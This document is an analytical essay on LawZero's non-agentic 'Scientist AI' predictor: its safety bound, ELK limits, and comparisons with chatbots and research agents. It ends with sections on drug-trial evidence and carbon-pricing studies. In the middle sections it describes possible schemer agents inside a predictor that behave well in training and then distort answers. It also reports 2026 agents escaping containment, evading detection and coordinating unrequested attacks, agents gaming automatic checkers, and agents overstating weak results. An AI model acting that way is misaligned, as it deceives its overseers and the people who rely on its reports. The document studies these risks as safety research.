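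With ρ = 0.1, an answer of 96% is a failure when the posterior is 85%, and so is an answer of 3% when the posterior is 15%. A predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ between 0 and 1, the share of people's queries on which it fails shrinks towards zero as training continues. In the example of the copied reports, an answer of 99% when the posterior is 20% would be a failure. An answer of 50% would also be badly wrong, but it would not count as a failure because the definition covers only confident errors.

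Bengio and colleagues' proof that the predictor will be cautious is short because it relies mainly on the assumption that the predictor's answers converge on the posterior for nearly all the queries it will face. Every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2 between the answer and the posterior, so failures must disappear as the gaps close. The guarantee is an average over likely queries, so a confident error could persist on a question that people seldom ask, perhaps one about a drug for a very rare disease.

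A predictor's caution is also measured only against the posterior, so a cautious predictor can still be wrong. If every available record suggests that a useless drug works, the predictor can assign a 99% probability to that false claim.

### The safety bound

The central theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor whose answers lead to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They then add a guardrail that withholds an answer if the predictor itself estimates that releasing it would raise the chance of H too much.

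A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, compared with a system that never answers, by more than A_safe, a limit the designers set. If they were willing to let the odds of H double, A_safe would be ln 2, about 0.69. The probabilities in this comparison come from the honest posterior, so a hazard that nobody could foresee from the data does not count against the predictor.

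The theorem says that at every step t of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both terms rely on sorting all possible predictors into bands by their score J, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band.

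Suppose that in each band at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and that training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000. Then the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million, whichever band training reaches. But if training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which holds for any probability.

The mathematics here is simple, and the case for safety depends on what goes into it.

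| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound holds if a finite C_bad exists | Proven |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proven |
| Confident errors die out if the predictor converges on the posterior | Proven |
| The predictor does converge on the posterior | Assumed |
| The guardrail would be adequate if the predictor matched the posterior | Assumed |
| Statements keep their ordinary meaning inside the system | Assumed, with informal support |
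| R_shell is small | Argued |
| C_bad is small | Argued |

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

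That number is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. This matters because a predictor with a hidden goal would not make its errors independently. If one predictor in a million had a single flaw that caused all 10,000 errors together, the share of dangerous predictors would be one in a million.

An appendix replaces this illustration with a more careful estimate. Within a band B, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most

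exp(K_B + K_B^μ + log N_H − d_B Ψ_B).

The last term, d_B Ψ_B, represents how rare dangerous predictors are, and it can grow with the number of questions a predictor answers. The other terms offset it. N_H is the number of patterns of error that could produce the harm, K_B^μ measures how much the random starting point favours these patterns, and K_B measures how much the features visible to training help to locate them by accident.

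Bengio and colleagues expect the last term to dominate, but they note that it can collapse if harmful errors barely affect J. For example, if questions about harm made up a tiny part of training, a predictor could get them wrong with little effect on J. They therefore require training to give such questions a minimum weight.

A simpler result does not require C_bad to be small. As computing power increases, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, so if the guardrail would be adequate using that posterior, the deployed system becomes safe in the limit. The result does not cover predictors that stop short of the limit, which every real predictor will.

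The bound offers little reassurance about the lung drug, because the theorem is about harms that need many coordinated errors, and one mistaken estimate could lead a health service to buy a useless drug. A predictor could therefore be safe by this standard and still favour drugs from large companies. Only the separate argument about accuracy addresses that bias, and it depends on the prior, the data and the assumption of convergence.

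### What the argument leaves out

The safety argument does not cover honest mistakes, a rigged prior or dataset, misuse, queries designed to trick the system, the safety of agents built on top of it, or the interaction of several such predictors. Bengio and colleagues also do not show that the dataset would contain enough information to identify a hazard from the posterior.

LawZero acknowledges in its announcement that the argument is "not an absolute guarantee". It also says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which goes further than the paper. The paper's safety bound shows only that dangerous predictors are rare if its conditions hold, and good predictions depend on separate assumptions. The guardrail also makes the system safer by withholding answers, some of which would have been accurate and useful.

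### Goals that form inside the predictor

Training might produce an agent inside the predictor even though nobody rewards it for acting like one. To forecast the effects of a levy, a network has to select what to pay attention to and which lines of reasoning to follow, and an internal process that pursues an aim could make those choices well. That process might pursue accurate prediction during training and then, once people act on the predictor's answers, try to make the world easier to predict. If it behaved perfectly until then, the predictor's training score would not reveal the problem.

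One reply is that such a process would have to develop gradually. An early, clumsy version would sometimes mistake a training question for a real one and distort its answer. That would worsen its score, and training would weaken whatever caused the distortion. But training could also make the process better at recognising when it can distort an answer without penalty, though this seems a more roundabout way to improve the score than ending the distortion.

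Bengio and colleagues reply that the cause of the errors doesn't matter. To do serious harm, an internal agent would have to produce a coordinated pattern of departures from the posterior, and such patterns are rare among predictors with similar scores. Another advantage of their design is that training can include the same kinds of questions about harm that the predictor will later get from the guardrail, and a predictor without memory can tell only from a query's wording whether it is in training. But training can include only a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so the wording of later queries may still differ in ways the predictor could detect.

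This objection weakens the claim that C_bad is small more than it weakens the claim that R_shell is small. Almost certainly, very few random networks are schemers, but the worry was always that training would create them. Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. They suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though the claim could still be false if researchers found none.

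### Beliefs that never reach the answer

A system may also know something that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call the problem of training a system to report what it believes "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that some kinds of training cannot guarantee a solution.

One example is a system that answers questions using weather reports. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine, so the developers can reward correct answers about rainfall but cannot check answers about sunshine. After training, the system might give its own best estimate of the sunshine, or it might give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. Both systems would score equally well on everything the developers can check.

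Friedl and colleagues show that a training method cannot guarantee the honest system if it selects systems only by their behaviour and does not favour some equally capable systems over others. This holds even if all the feedback during training is correct. They say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both this paper and LawZero's, which came out a month later and does not cite the theorem.

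The theorem does not show that LawZero's design must fail. The design calls for an objective that scores one predictor above all others, on unobserved statements as well as observed ones. Such an objective would give different scores to the honest system and the one that tells people what they would believe. The hard part is building that objective, especially making sure that the statements inside the system mean what we think they mean.

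The system might come to treat the latent statement "this drug slows the loss of lung capacity" as meaning "expert reviewers would conclude that this drug slows the loss of lung capacity". In most of the data, the two are true or false together. But if a sponsor hides an unfavourable trial and fools the reviewers, the second can be true while the first is false. A system using the first meaning might notice odd patterns in the remaining data and answer 40%, while one using the second would answer 95%. The second system would be reporting the experts' opinion as a fact about lungs, which contextualization was supposed to prevent.

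Bengio and colleagues argue that the system should learn the ordinary meaning because it explains the data more simply. A single fact about the drug can account for spirometer readings, papers in several languages and the reviewers' conclusions, whereas a hidden meaning would need extra explanation. This argument is plausible when the data contain many direct measurements, but weaker when nearly all the evidence is what people said, because the system then needs a detailed model of the reviewers anyway and could reuse it to answer the question.

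The idea that training can leave a predictor with no stake in its answers is an assumption to test. For instance, researchers could ask about a claim stated as fact and the same claim attributed to a source, and check that the system separates the two. They could also check whether its answer stays the same when they paraphrase or translate the question.

The Explainer gives some further protection because it must state its reasoning in words that people can inspect and the predictor can check. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is only a partial solution. The network could contain beliefs that it cannot express as statements, or a hidden agent that gives sensible explanations while distorting the answers that matter. They argue that the safety bound still applies, since the distortions would have to be coordinated to do serious harm.

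The published summary of Bengio's keynote talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* states this hope more strongly, saying that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. That might be good enough for a guardrail, but a doctor would want more. If the network had learned to recognise early lung damage in the raw readings but could not express it in a statement, its 60% for the drug might be honest and still omit the most important information it had.

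### Inference that no computer can finish

The predictor can only approximate the posterior, since nobody can calculate it exactly. Bengio and colleagues reply that a rough approximation gives the predictor no incentive to influence the world, because calculation errors are not rewards. This is a fair point about safety, but for accuracy they rely on more computing power, safety margins and letting the predictor decline questions.

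Suppose the predictor's answers are almost always within a margin δ of the posterior. If it says 60% and δ is 5 percentage points, the posterior is almost certainly between 55% and 65%. But the paper gives no method for finding δ, and if δ were 30 points, the same answer would be almost useless to a doctor.

The predictor could help estimate its own error. "The posterior probability that this drug works is between 50% and 70%" is a mathematical claim about a fixed prior and dataset, so it is either true or false, even if nobody ever learns whether the drug works. A user could ask the predictor how likely that claim is, and a low probability would be a reason not to rely on its 60% estimate for the drug. This is one way to produce the intervals that Bengio wants around each probability. But both probabilities would come from the same network. If it failed to account for ten news articles being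 based on one press release, its probability for the interval might be too high, just like its probability for the drug.

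## Choosing between a pure predictor, a chatbot and an AI that investigates

LawZero has not yet trained its predictor, so a doctor who wants a probability for the lung drug today could instead use a general language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, or a research agent. A research agent is a language model inside a program that lets it search the web, run code and, in some laboratories, order experiments. Both can find information that the predictor could not, but their training gives them more ways to acquire a stake in the answer.

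### Asking a language model for a number

Language models calculate the probability that a piece of text comes next, not the probability that a statement is true, as LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* points out. If a chatbot tells a doctor that a drug has a 60% chance of working, it wrote "60%" because its training made that a likely reply. The estimate may still be good, since people who write about drugs often know a lot about them, but ordinary training doesn't force it to be consistent with the model's other answers.

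*Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether frontier models are consistent anyway. It tests them on the averaging rule that LawZero's predictor would follow on its slower route, in cases where the model has to infer the latent statement from evidence in its context. Suppose a chatbot gives the drug a 70% chance of working when the doctor asks directly. When she breaks the question up, it gives a 60% chance that the trial was well run, an 80% chance that the drug works if it was, and a 30% chance if it was not. Together these imply

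0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%.

At least one of the four numbers must be wrong, and a sponsor who wanted the higher figure could get it by asking directly. Anyone can run this check on a chatbot today.

Researchers use language models like these as stand-ins for LawZero's predictor. If a stand-in fails a test, that shows a problem with current models but not with LawZero's design, which would train the predictor differently. If it passes, a model may not need LawZero's training to have the property being tested, at least for the questions in the test.

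The easiest thing for a chatbot to learn is what the person asking has in mind. It can ask the doctor whether her patients are already on oxygen and help her turn "will it work?" into a statement that can be tested against evidence. LawZero does not plan to train the predictor for any conversational role. But training for conversation also gives a chatbot an incentive to seek its users' approval.

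### Finding out what nobody has measured

A predictor can only work with the data it has. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine two theories that fit all past observations equally well. Their system would average across both rather than look for an experiment to decide between them.

For example, the lung drug should also help patients on oxygen if it works by calming inflammation, but not if it works by loosening mucus. If nobody has measured inflammation in patients who take the drug, the best estimate might stay at 50% however much computing power LawZero buys. An agent with access to a laboratory could order blood tests to measure it.

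An agent can't experiment on a whole country, but it could still learn something new about the carbon levy. It could download fuel sales for every region, compare regions on either side of a border where the tax changes, and produce an estimate that no one has published.

The freedom to choose analyses also makes it easier to get a wrong answer. If a levy has no effect, and each analysis has a 5% chance of finding a significant one by luck, then 20 independent analyses have a 64% chance of producing at least one such result. An agent whose training rewarded striking results would have a reason to report only the significant ones. A ministry can guard against this by fixing the method in advance, keeping a log of every analysis and holding back some data for a final check.

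### What research agents have achieved

The review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) reports that laboratories have confirmed findings from several "AI scientists", but it calls the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, "still often anecdotal". In mathematics, an AI can try huge numbers of solutions because a program can check each one at almost no cost, but a biomedical test is slow and expensive and often gives only part of the answer.

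The British funding agency ARIA has started experimenting with AI in science. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes systems that propose hypotheses, run experiments in automated laboratories, process the results and start again.

Most published results for agents that do AI research come from tasks that a computer can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field, and the examples below come from its list.

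| System | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Search for better algorithms | Improvements on mathematical and computing tasks, scored automatically |
| Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher | Train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision | Beat a limited human comparison, scored automatically |
| Prime Intellect's NanoGPT agents | Speed up the training of a small language model | Beat the human baseline, scored automatically |
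| AI Scientist-v2 | Write workshop papers from start to finish | One of three papers scored above the acceptance threshold |
| Zochi | Write a full language-research paper | A leading conference accepted it, after humans helped with the manuscript and the replies to reviewers |

The last two results are weaker evidence than the others, because acceptance by reviewers does not confirm a finding. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

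Kirgis and colleagues therefore ran a different test, giving the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional computing credits and full web access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Each agent spent less than half of its model credits. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and when automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the design. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

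The agents proposed ideas close to those of the original authors, tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and then presented weak negative results as real findings, a failure that matters a great deal for judging hypotheses. In the earlier example of a drug that slows the loss of lung capacity by 60 ml, a trial with 100 patients in each group would miss the effect about 60% of the time. Even an agent with no stake in the result would often dismiss a useful drug if it ran such a trial and reported a negative result as "no effect".

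The evidence is thin. It covers only two projects, both in AI research, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. For now, the results support using agents for searches and calculations that someone else can check, but not for deciding when the evidence is good enough.

### Why tools might lose to agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work as a tool, like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that tool AIs will lose out to agents because agents are more useful and more intelligent.

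Human review limits how useful a fast AI can be. If review takes half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. As the AI improves, removing the human becomes more tempting, and the human may become worse at spotting its mistakes. Gwern gives the example of people who played chess with computers as partners. They once contributed a great deal, but as the programs got better, human errors, including misclicks, increasingly decided the games.

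This argument is strong for share trading, where a delay of a second can be expensive. It is weaker for a drug or a levy, because a health service can usually wait a week for a committee and needs an answer that patients and manufacturers have reason to accept.

Gwern's second argument, which is more serious for anyone who wants an accurate judge, is that a system learns more from the same effort if it can choose what to look at next. For instance, a trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed design would need. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

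However, many of the "actions" in this argument take place inside the computer, such as deciding which parts of an input get the most computation. The generator in LawZero's design already directs attention in roughly this way. A network that spends longer on a trial's safety tables gains nothing if the drug succeeds, so this kind of choice doesn't give it a stake in the result. The argument is much harder to answer when progress depends on new data from the world.

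Even if an agent can imitate a tool, one trained to get results may not answer as a disinterested tool would, and the doctor needs to know whether it will.

### Why a judge might be better off without goals

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated on cyber attacks that nobody had requested. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio traces this behaviour to how developers train agents. He blames imitation and rewards, as he does for chatbots, but agents are rewarded for solving problems and completing tasks with software tools as well as for pleasing human raters.

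Once training ends, the system keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming. According to Bengio, larger models that train for longer are better at finding actions that achieve their goals, including actions their developers never considered. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so an agent may pursue them even if no one asked it to. Agents whose goals overlap also have a reason to communicate and work together.

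The same process could affect an agent that investigates the levy. If an automatic checker marks its report, the agent may earn more reward by working out what the checker accepts than by working out what happened to emissions. A more capable agent would be better at both, so its report would not necessarily be more trustworthy.

Other people can also reproduce a pure predictor's results. It keeps no memory between questions and does not choose its own evidence, so the manufacturer and its critics can give it the same file and check that they get the same probability. An agent may follow different links on each run, and any bias it has can affect which trials it finds before anyone weighs them.

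Bengio presents his account as a set of hypotheses, and the incidents fit it well. They show that some agents trained by current methods behave badly, but not that LawZero's training would prevent this, because nobody has yet compared systems trained in these two ways at a similar level of ability. He also notes that models get most of their data about the world during the first stage of training, when they only learn to predict. This gives some reason to hope that a system could know a great deal without later being trained to act.

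### The chess player made from a classifier

Fornasiere and colleagues say that a chess engine has a goal and an evenly weighted classifier does not, but this difference may be only a matter of labels. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on recorded games to estimate the chance that each possible move leads to a win. A friend then writes a few lines of code that always play the top-rated move. Together, the classifier and the code play to win, although nobody has changed the classifier.

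This objection is right that the combination is an agent by any reasonable definition. But this classifier still differs from one that is trying to win. Suppose the friend changes the code to play the lowest-rated move instead. This classifier would give the same ratings as before, so the combination would start losing. A classifier that was trying to win, and knew about the change, would give its best move the lowest rating and keep winning.

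Whether the lung drug slows the loss of lung capacity does not depend on how a health service plans to use the answer. If the service announces that it will buy any drug rated above 70%, a predictor without a stake should leave its estimate at 68%, but a system that favoured the manufacturer could raise it to 71%.

A contributor to an older online discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, made a similar distinction. They said a tool tends to work out its answer separately from how to present it, so it doesn't choose its wording to make the answer come true.

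The difference is still one of degree. Training a system on a company's share price over several years would push it strongly towards steering the world, while training it to match a fixed set of records would push it much less. But as the objection shows, we can infer little about a whole system from calling one of its components "non-agentic".

### Agency that people can read

Bengio and colleagues accept this, but reply that any agency the system needs can go into separate code that people can inspect. The health service's rule, "if the probability is above 70%, buy the drug", would be a visible line in a program. Patients could argue that 70% is too high, and an auditor could check who changed it. In an agent trained by trial and error, the equivalent preference may be spread across billions of numbers in the network.

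The same approach could let the system investigate. Bengio and colleagues argued in their 2025 proposal that researchers could use a predictor's probabilities to design experiments, without training an agent by reinforcement learning. One standard method is to calculate how much each experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty.

Suppose the predictor gives even odds to the inflammation and mucus theories of the lung drug. It also estimates that a blood test would show less inflammation 90% of the time under the first theory and 20% of the time under the second. The test would therefore show less inflammation 55% of the time overall. Such a result would raise the probability of the inflammation theory to 82%, and the opposite result would lower it to 11%. The expected gain in information is

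H(0.55) − ½[H(0.9) + H(0.2)] ≈ 0.40 bits,

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question. Settling the choice between the theories completely would be worth 1 bit. Repeating the original trial would be worth nothing for this purpose if both theories predicted the same chance of success.

A short program could get these probabilities from the predictor, rank possible experiments by how much information each is expected to provide, and show the ranking to a scientist. The predictor itself would gain nothing from any particular result. The program should also account for cost and harm, because a highly informative experiment might withhold a good treatment from very ill patients.

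Bengio and colleagues set conditions for letting the system use tools such as search engines. It may use a tool only to answer the current question more accurately. The predictor must receive the results only as context, after the pipeline has recorded who said what, and the results must not train it to influence the world through its searches. If a learned component picks the searches, it should be judged by the predictor's accuracy score, not by anything that happens in the world. They leave the design of a full agent to later work.

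Readable code does not always make a system's behaviour predictable. The instruction "carry out the plan most likely to cut emissions" fits on one line, but its effects depend on which plans the generator suggests and how the predictor rates them. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks a capable AI for the best plan within their resources, the AI is itself one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. An auditor would therefore have to examine the plans as well as the code.

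### Which system to use

A finished predictor would suit questions where there is plenty of evidence but most of it comes from people with something to gain, such as whether the drug's published trials support the manufacturer's claims. Until one exists, a doctor could give a fixed file of evidence to several language models and check whether their answers are consistent. She could use a chatbot beforehand to word the question, but she should give the judging models a neutral version that leaves out her side of the conversation.

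A research agent is the better choice when the answer is not yet known but can be reliably checked once found. For example, it could look for a calculation error in the ministry's emissions model, because anyone can rerun the corrected model. It could also collect every registered trial of the lung drug, if it follows a search plan fixed in advance and logs what it leaves out. A separate model should then estimate the probability, so the system that gathered the evidence does not also judge it.

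If the question needs a new experiment, scientists can use a predictor or a language model to compare the options, but they should choose the experiment themselves. For the lung drug, the experiment might be the blood test. The levy might need a trial in randomly chosen regions, which would cost far more and require a government's consent.

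## Turning biased evidence into a probability

Any system a doctor or ministry chooses has to turn reports, many by people with something to gain, into a probability. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, is a good test because several drugs for it did well in small trials and then disappointed. A company usually looks for signs of benefit in a phase 2 trial with tens or hundreds of patients, then runs larger phase 3 trials before asking regulators for approval.

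### Lung drugs that looked promising

Pamrevlumab is an antibody against a protein that promotes scarring. In a phase 2 trial, 103 patients received the drug or a placebo for 48 weeks. The review *Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* reports that lung capacity, as a percentage of the normal value, fell by 2.9 points in the drug group and 7.2 points in the placebo group. The drug appeared to prevent about 60% of the decline, although another review, *Advances in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis diagnosis and treatment*, gives a figure of about 70%. Only 78 patients completed the study.

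The phase 3 result was much less impressive. *Pulmonary Fibrosis and Diabetes Mellitus* reports that lung capacity fell by 260 ml with the drug and 330 ml with the placebo. The 70 ml difference had a 95% confidence interval from −60 to 190 ml, so it was not statistically significant.

Ziritaxestat did worse. In phase 2, lung capacity rose by 25 ml over 12 weeks in patients on the drug and fell by 70 ml in those on the placebo, but the study had only 23 patients. According to *The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, the two phase 3 trials that followed both ended early because the drug did not slow the loss of lung capacity and death rates were higher among patients taking it. A third drug, BMS-986020, did slow the loss in phase 2, but that trial also ended early because the drug raised liver enzymes and caused three cases of gallbladder inflammation, according to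 *Beyond attenuation*. A drug can therefore slow the loss of lung capacity and still never reach patients.

Promising drugs for this disease don't always fail in phase 3. Pirfenidone and nintedanib succeeded and are now standard care. Reviewers single out pamrevlumab and ziritaxestat because they failed.

Failing in phase 3 also does not prove that a drug doesn't work. Suppose we ask whether pamrevlumab saves at least 50 ml, the threshold in the running drug question. After seeing the phase 3 result, someone who had no prior view of the effect's size would put the probability at about 62%. Someone who expected about two-thirds of such drugs to have true effects within 50 ml of zero would put it at about 28%. The answers differ this much because the trial was too imprecise to outweigh the starting beliefs.

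### Choosing a base rate

A sensible starting belief is the base rate, the share of similar drugs that turned out to work. It is hard to decide which drugs are similar and what counts as working. For this disease, *The Plastic Interplay between Lung Regeneration Phenomena and Fibrotic Evolution* quotes an estimate from GlobalData, a commercial data company, that a drug in phase 1 has a 66% chance of reaching phase 2. That figure is weak evidence about whether the drug works, because phase 1 mainly tests safety and a company can advance a drug for business reasons.

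The trade association BIO counted drugs for all diseases between 2011 and 2020. About 29% of those in phase 2 moved on to phase 3, and about 58% of those in phase 3 led to an application for approval. These figures are more useful, but they mix lung disease with fields where drugs succeed more or less often.

The base rate also has to match the stage at which the new evidence arrives. Most drugs enter phase 3 only because their phase 2 results looked good. If an evaluator starts from the 58% figure and then raises it because phase 2 went well, it counts the phase 2 result twice.

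### What a positive phase 2 result is worth

Suppose 30% of the drugs that enter phase 2 for a lung disease work. A working drug has an 80% chance of a positive phase 2 result, and a useless one has a 10% chance. All three numbers are invented. The calculation is easiest with odds:

odds after the trial = odds before the trial × (80% ÷ 10%).

The odds start at 3 to 7. The trial multiplies them by 8, which gives 24 to 7, or a probability of 77%.

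Now suppose the sponsor measured lung capacity, walking distance and scarring at several dates, and reported whichever result looked best. Everything in the published report could still be true. But if picking the best result raises a useless drug's chance of a positive report from 10% to 30%, the trial multiplies the odds that the drug works by only 2.7, and the probability that it works is 53%.

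| Share of such drugs that work | After a positive result, honest reporting | After a positive result, selective reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 23% |
| 30% | 77% | 53% |
| 50% | 89% | 73% |

An investor would want the chance of success in phase 3. If the phase 3 trial has 90% power, meaning that it detects a working drug nine times in ten, and gives a false success 2.5% of the time, then

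P(success) = 0.9 × P(works) + 0.025 × P(does not work).

The chance of success is 70% with honest reporting and 49% with selective reporting. Neither figure accounts for drugs that fail because they are toxic, as BMS-986020 did.

Unpublished trials can matter even more. If a sponsor ran two phase 2 trials and published only the positive one, a reader who takes the report at face value will put the probability that the drug works at 77%. That probability drops to 68% if the reader knows that the sponsor always runs two trials and publishes the better result, because a useless drug has a 19% chance of succeeding in at least one of them. If a trial registry shows that the other trial failed, the probability falls to 43%. An evaluator therefore gains more from a list of every trial the sponsor started than from a closer reading of the published one.

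### How much sponsorship changes results

The jump from 10% to 30% was invented, but *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) gives evidence on the size of the real distortion. It reviews 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry funding. Sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (Medical Xpress, 2017). Their conclusions also agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies.

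The usual checks on trial quality would not have revealed this. The journal version, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), reports no difference in how well sponsored and other studies randomised patients, followed them up or avoided selective reporting of outcomes. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who received the drug. Lundh and colleagues infer an industry bias that standard assessments cannot explain. A company can run a trial properly and still choose a weak comparison treatment or a dose that favours its drug.

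The 1.27 figure is hard to use in a calculation because it compares studies of different drugs. In the example above, 31% of honestly reported trials are positive, and multiplying that by 1.27 gives 39%. If all the extra successes come from useless drugs, a positive sponsored trial means a 61% chance that the drug works, down from 77%. But companies may be better at choosing which drugs to test. If that explains all the extra successes, about 42% of their drugs work instead of 30%, and the chance after a positive trial is 85%.

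The same statistic is therefore compatible with trusting sponsored trials less or more. Data on how much sponsorship inflates a drug's measured benefit would help. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 papers in the review looked at this, but their results varied too much in form and substance for the reviewers to combine.

LawZero's contextualization would at least keep the sponsor's name attached to each claim. Bengio and colleagues expect this to let the predictor weight sources by reliability. To do that well, the predictor would need cases where the truth about a sponsored drug later became known, such as pamrevlumab's phase 3 trial, because learning that sponsors' results are often favourable is not enough to judge how reliable they are.

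### One dataset, many answers

Analysts can reach different results from the same data even without a financial incentive to do so. Raphael Silberzahn and his colleagues gave 29 teams the same football records and asked them whether referees show more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for players with darker skin ranged from slightly lower than for players with lighter skin to almost three times as high.

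Political views can push these choices in one direction. George Borjas and Nate Breznau examined 71 teams that had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects on support than teams that opposed it. Borjas and Breznau traced the gap to the statistical models the teams chose. A ministry's economists could bias an estimate of a levy's effects in the same way while believing every step of their analysis.

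An evaluator should therefore treat a published estimate as one of many that competent people could have obtained from the same data. Suppose a study finds that a levy cut emissions by 7%, with a standard error of 2 points. If the choice of method typically moves such estimates by 3 points, the combined uncertainty is √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 points. This adjustment takes the result from highly significant to just short of the usual 5% significance threshold.

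It would be better to have a language model run hundreds of reasonable analyses and report the whole spread of results. That would show how much the result depends on the method, although someone would still have to decide which analyses are reasonable.

### What carbon prices have done

The closest thing to a base rate for the levy comes from Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*. They collected 80 studies of 21 schemes, some of them carbon taxes and others trading systems, in which a government caps emissions and firms trade permits. They converted 483 estimates to a common measure, the percentage difference between actual emissions and estimated emissions without the scheme. The average cut was 10.4%.

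Journals and researchers tend to favour significant results, which inflates such averages. Suppose a levy really cuts emissions by 5%, and every study of it has a standard error of 5 points. Only about 17% of the studies will find a significant effect, and their average estimate will be about 12.5%, two and a half times the true effect.

Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found signs of this bias. To correct for it, they kept only the estimates with adequate statistical power, about 30% of the total, and the average cut dropped to 6.8%. An evaluator that used the uncorrected figure would overstate the effect by half.

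Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same estimates in *The Power of Carbon Pricing*. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues had said in their abstract that at least 17 of the 21 schemes had substantially reduced emissions, and the press release was headlined "Carbon pricing works". In their main analysis, they had screened out weak study designs and underpowered estimates separately. When Piseddu and colleagues applied both screens together, 13 effective schemes were left.

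They then challenged how the original team had judged power. A study's power depends on the size of the effect it is looking for, which the team had assumed was the uncorrected average of 10.4% for every scheme. Piseddu and colleagues used each scheme's own average instead. That left nine effective schemes: eight regional pilots in China and the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which covers power plants in the north-eastern United States. Because both teams pooled the Chinese pilots into a single estimate, the evidence for the nine schemes comes from only two estimates.

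Piseddu and colleagues make a good case against the headline. Their count is less helpful for forecasting because it drops schemes with noisy evidence, and noisy evidence doesn't show that a scheme failed. They acknowledge that the data cannot support the claim that carbon pricing is ineffective either. An evaluator should keep the noisy studies but give them little weight, after allowing for results that researchers probably never published.

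The AI should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (Fernández Salguero, 2025), a review of existing reviews, rated the evidence that carbon taxes and trading systems reduce emissions as "moderate certainty". It relies heavily on Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues, so it adds little independent support, and it came out before the reanalysis.

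### Searching for large falls in emissions

Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, searched 41 countries and four sectors for sudden falls in emissions relative to control groups, rather than picking a policy and measuring its effect. They found 69 falls, averaging 19.4%. Using a database of about 1,500 policies, they then matched 63 of the falls to at least one policy that a government had introduced or tightened around the same time.

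The method only detects large effects, with a minimum of between 4.5% and 13%, so it would miss a useful policy that cut emissions by 3%. Dividing 63 by 1,500, which gives about 4%, therefore does not produce a success rate. For the same reason, 19.4% is far too high a forecast for a typical new policy. Stechemesser and colleagues warn against treating their estimates as average effects.

The matching is also weaker evidence than it appears. If we scattered 1,500 policies at random over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, at least one policy would fall within two years of any given date about 84% of the time, and within one year about 67% of the time. Stechemesser and colleagues matched 91% of the falls, which is better than chance but not by much. Real policies cluster in some countries and periods, so this comparison is only rough.

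Even a convincing match rarely isolates the effect of one policy. Britain introduced a minimum carbon price for power producers in 2013, and its electricity emissions fell sharply in 2015 and 2016. During the same period, the government also subsidised renewable energy, tightened air pollution standards and announced an end to coal power. About 70% of the matched falls coincided with two or more policies.

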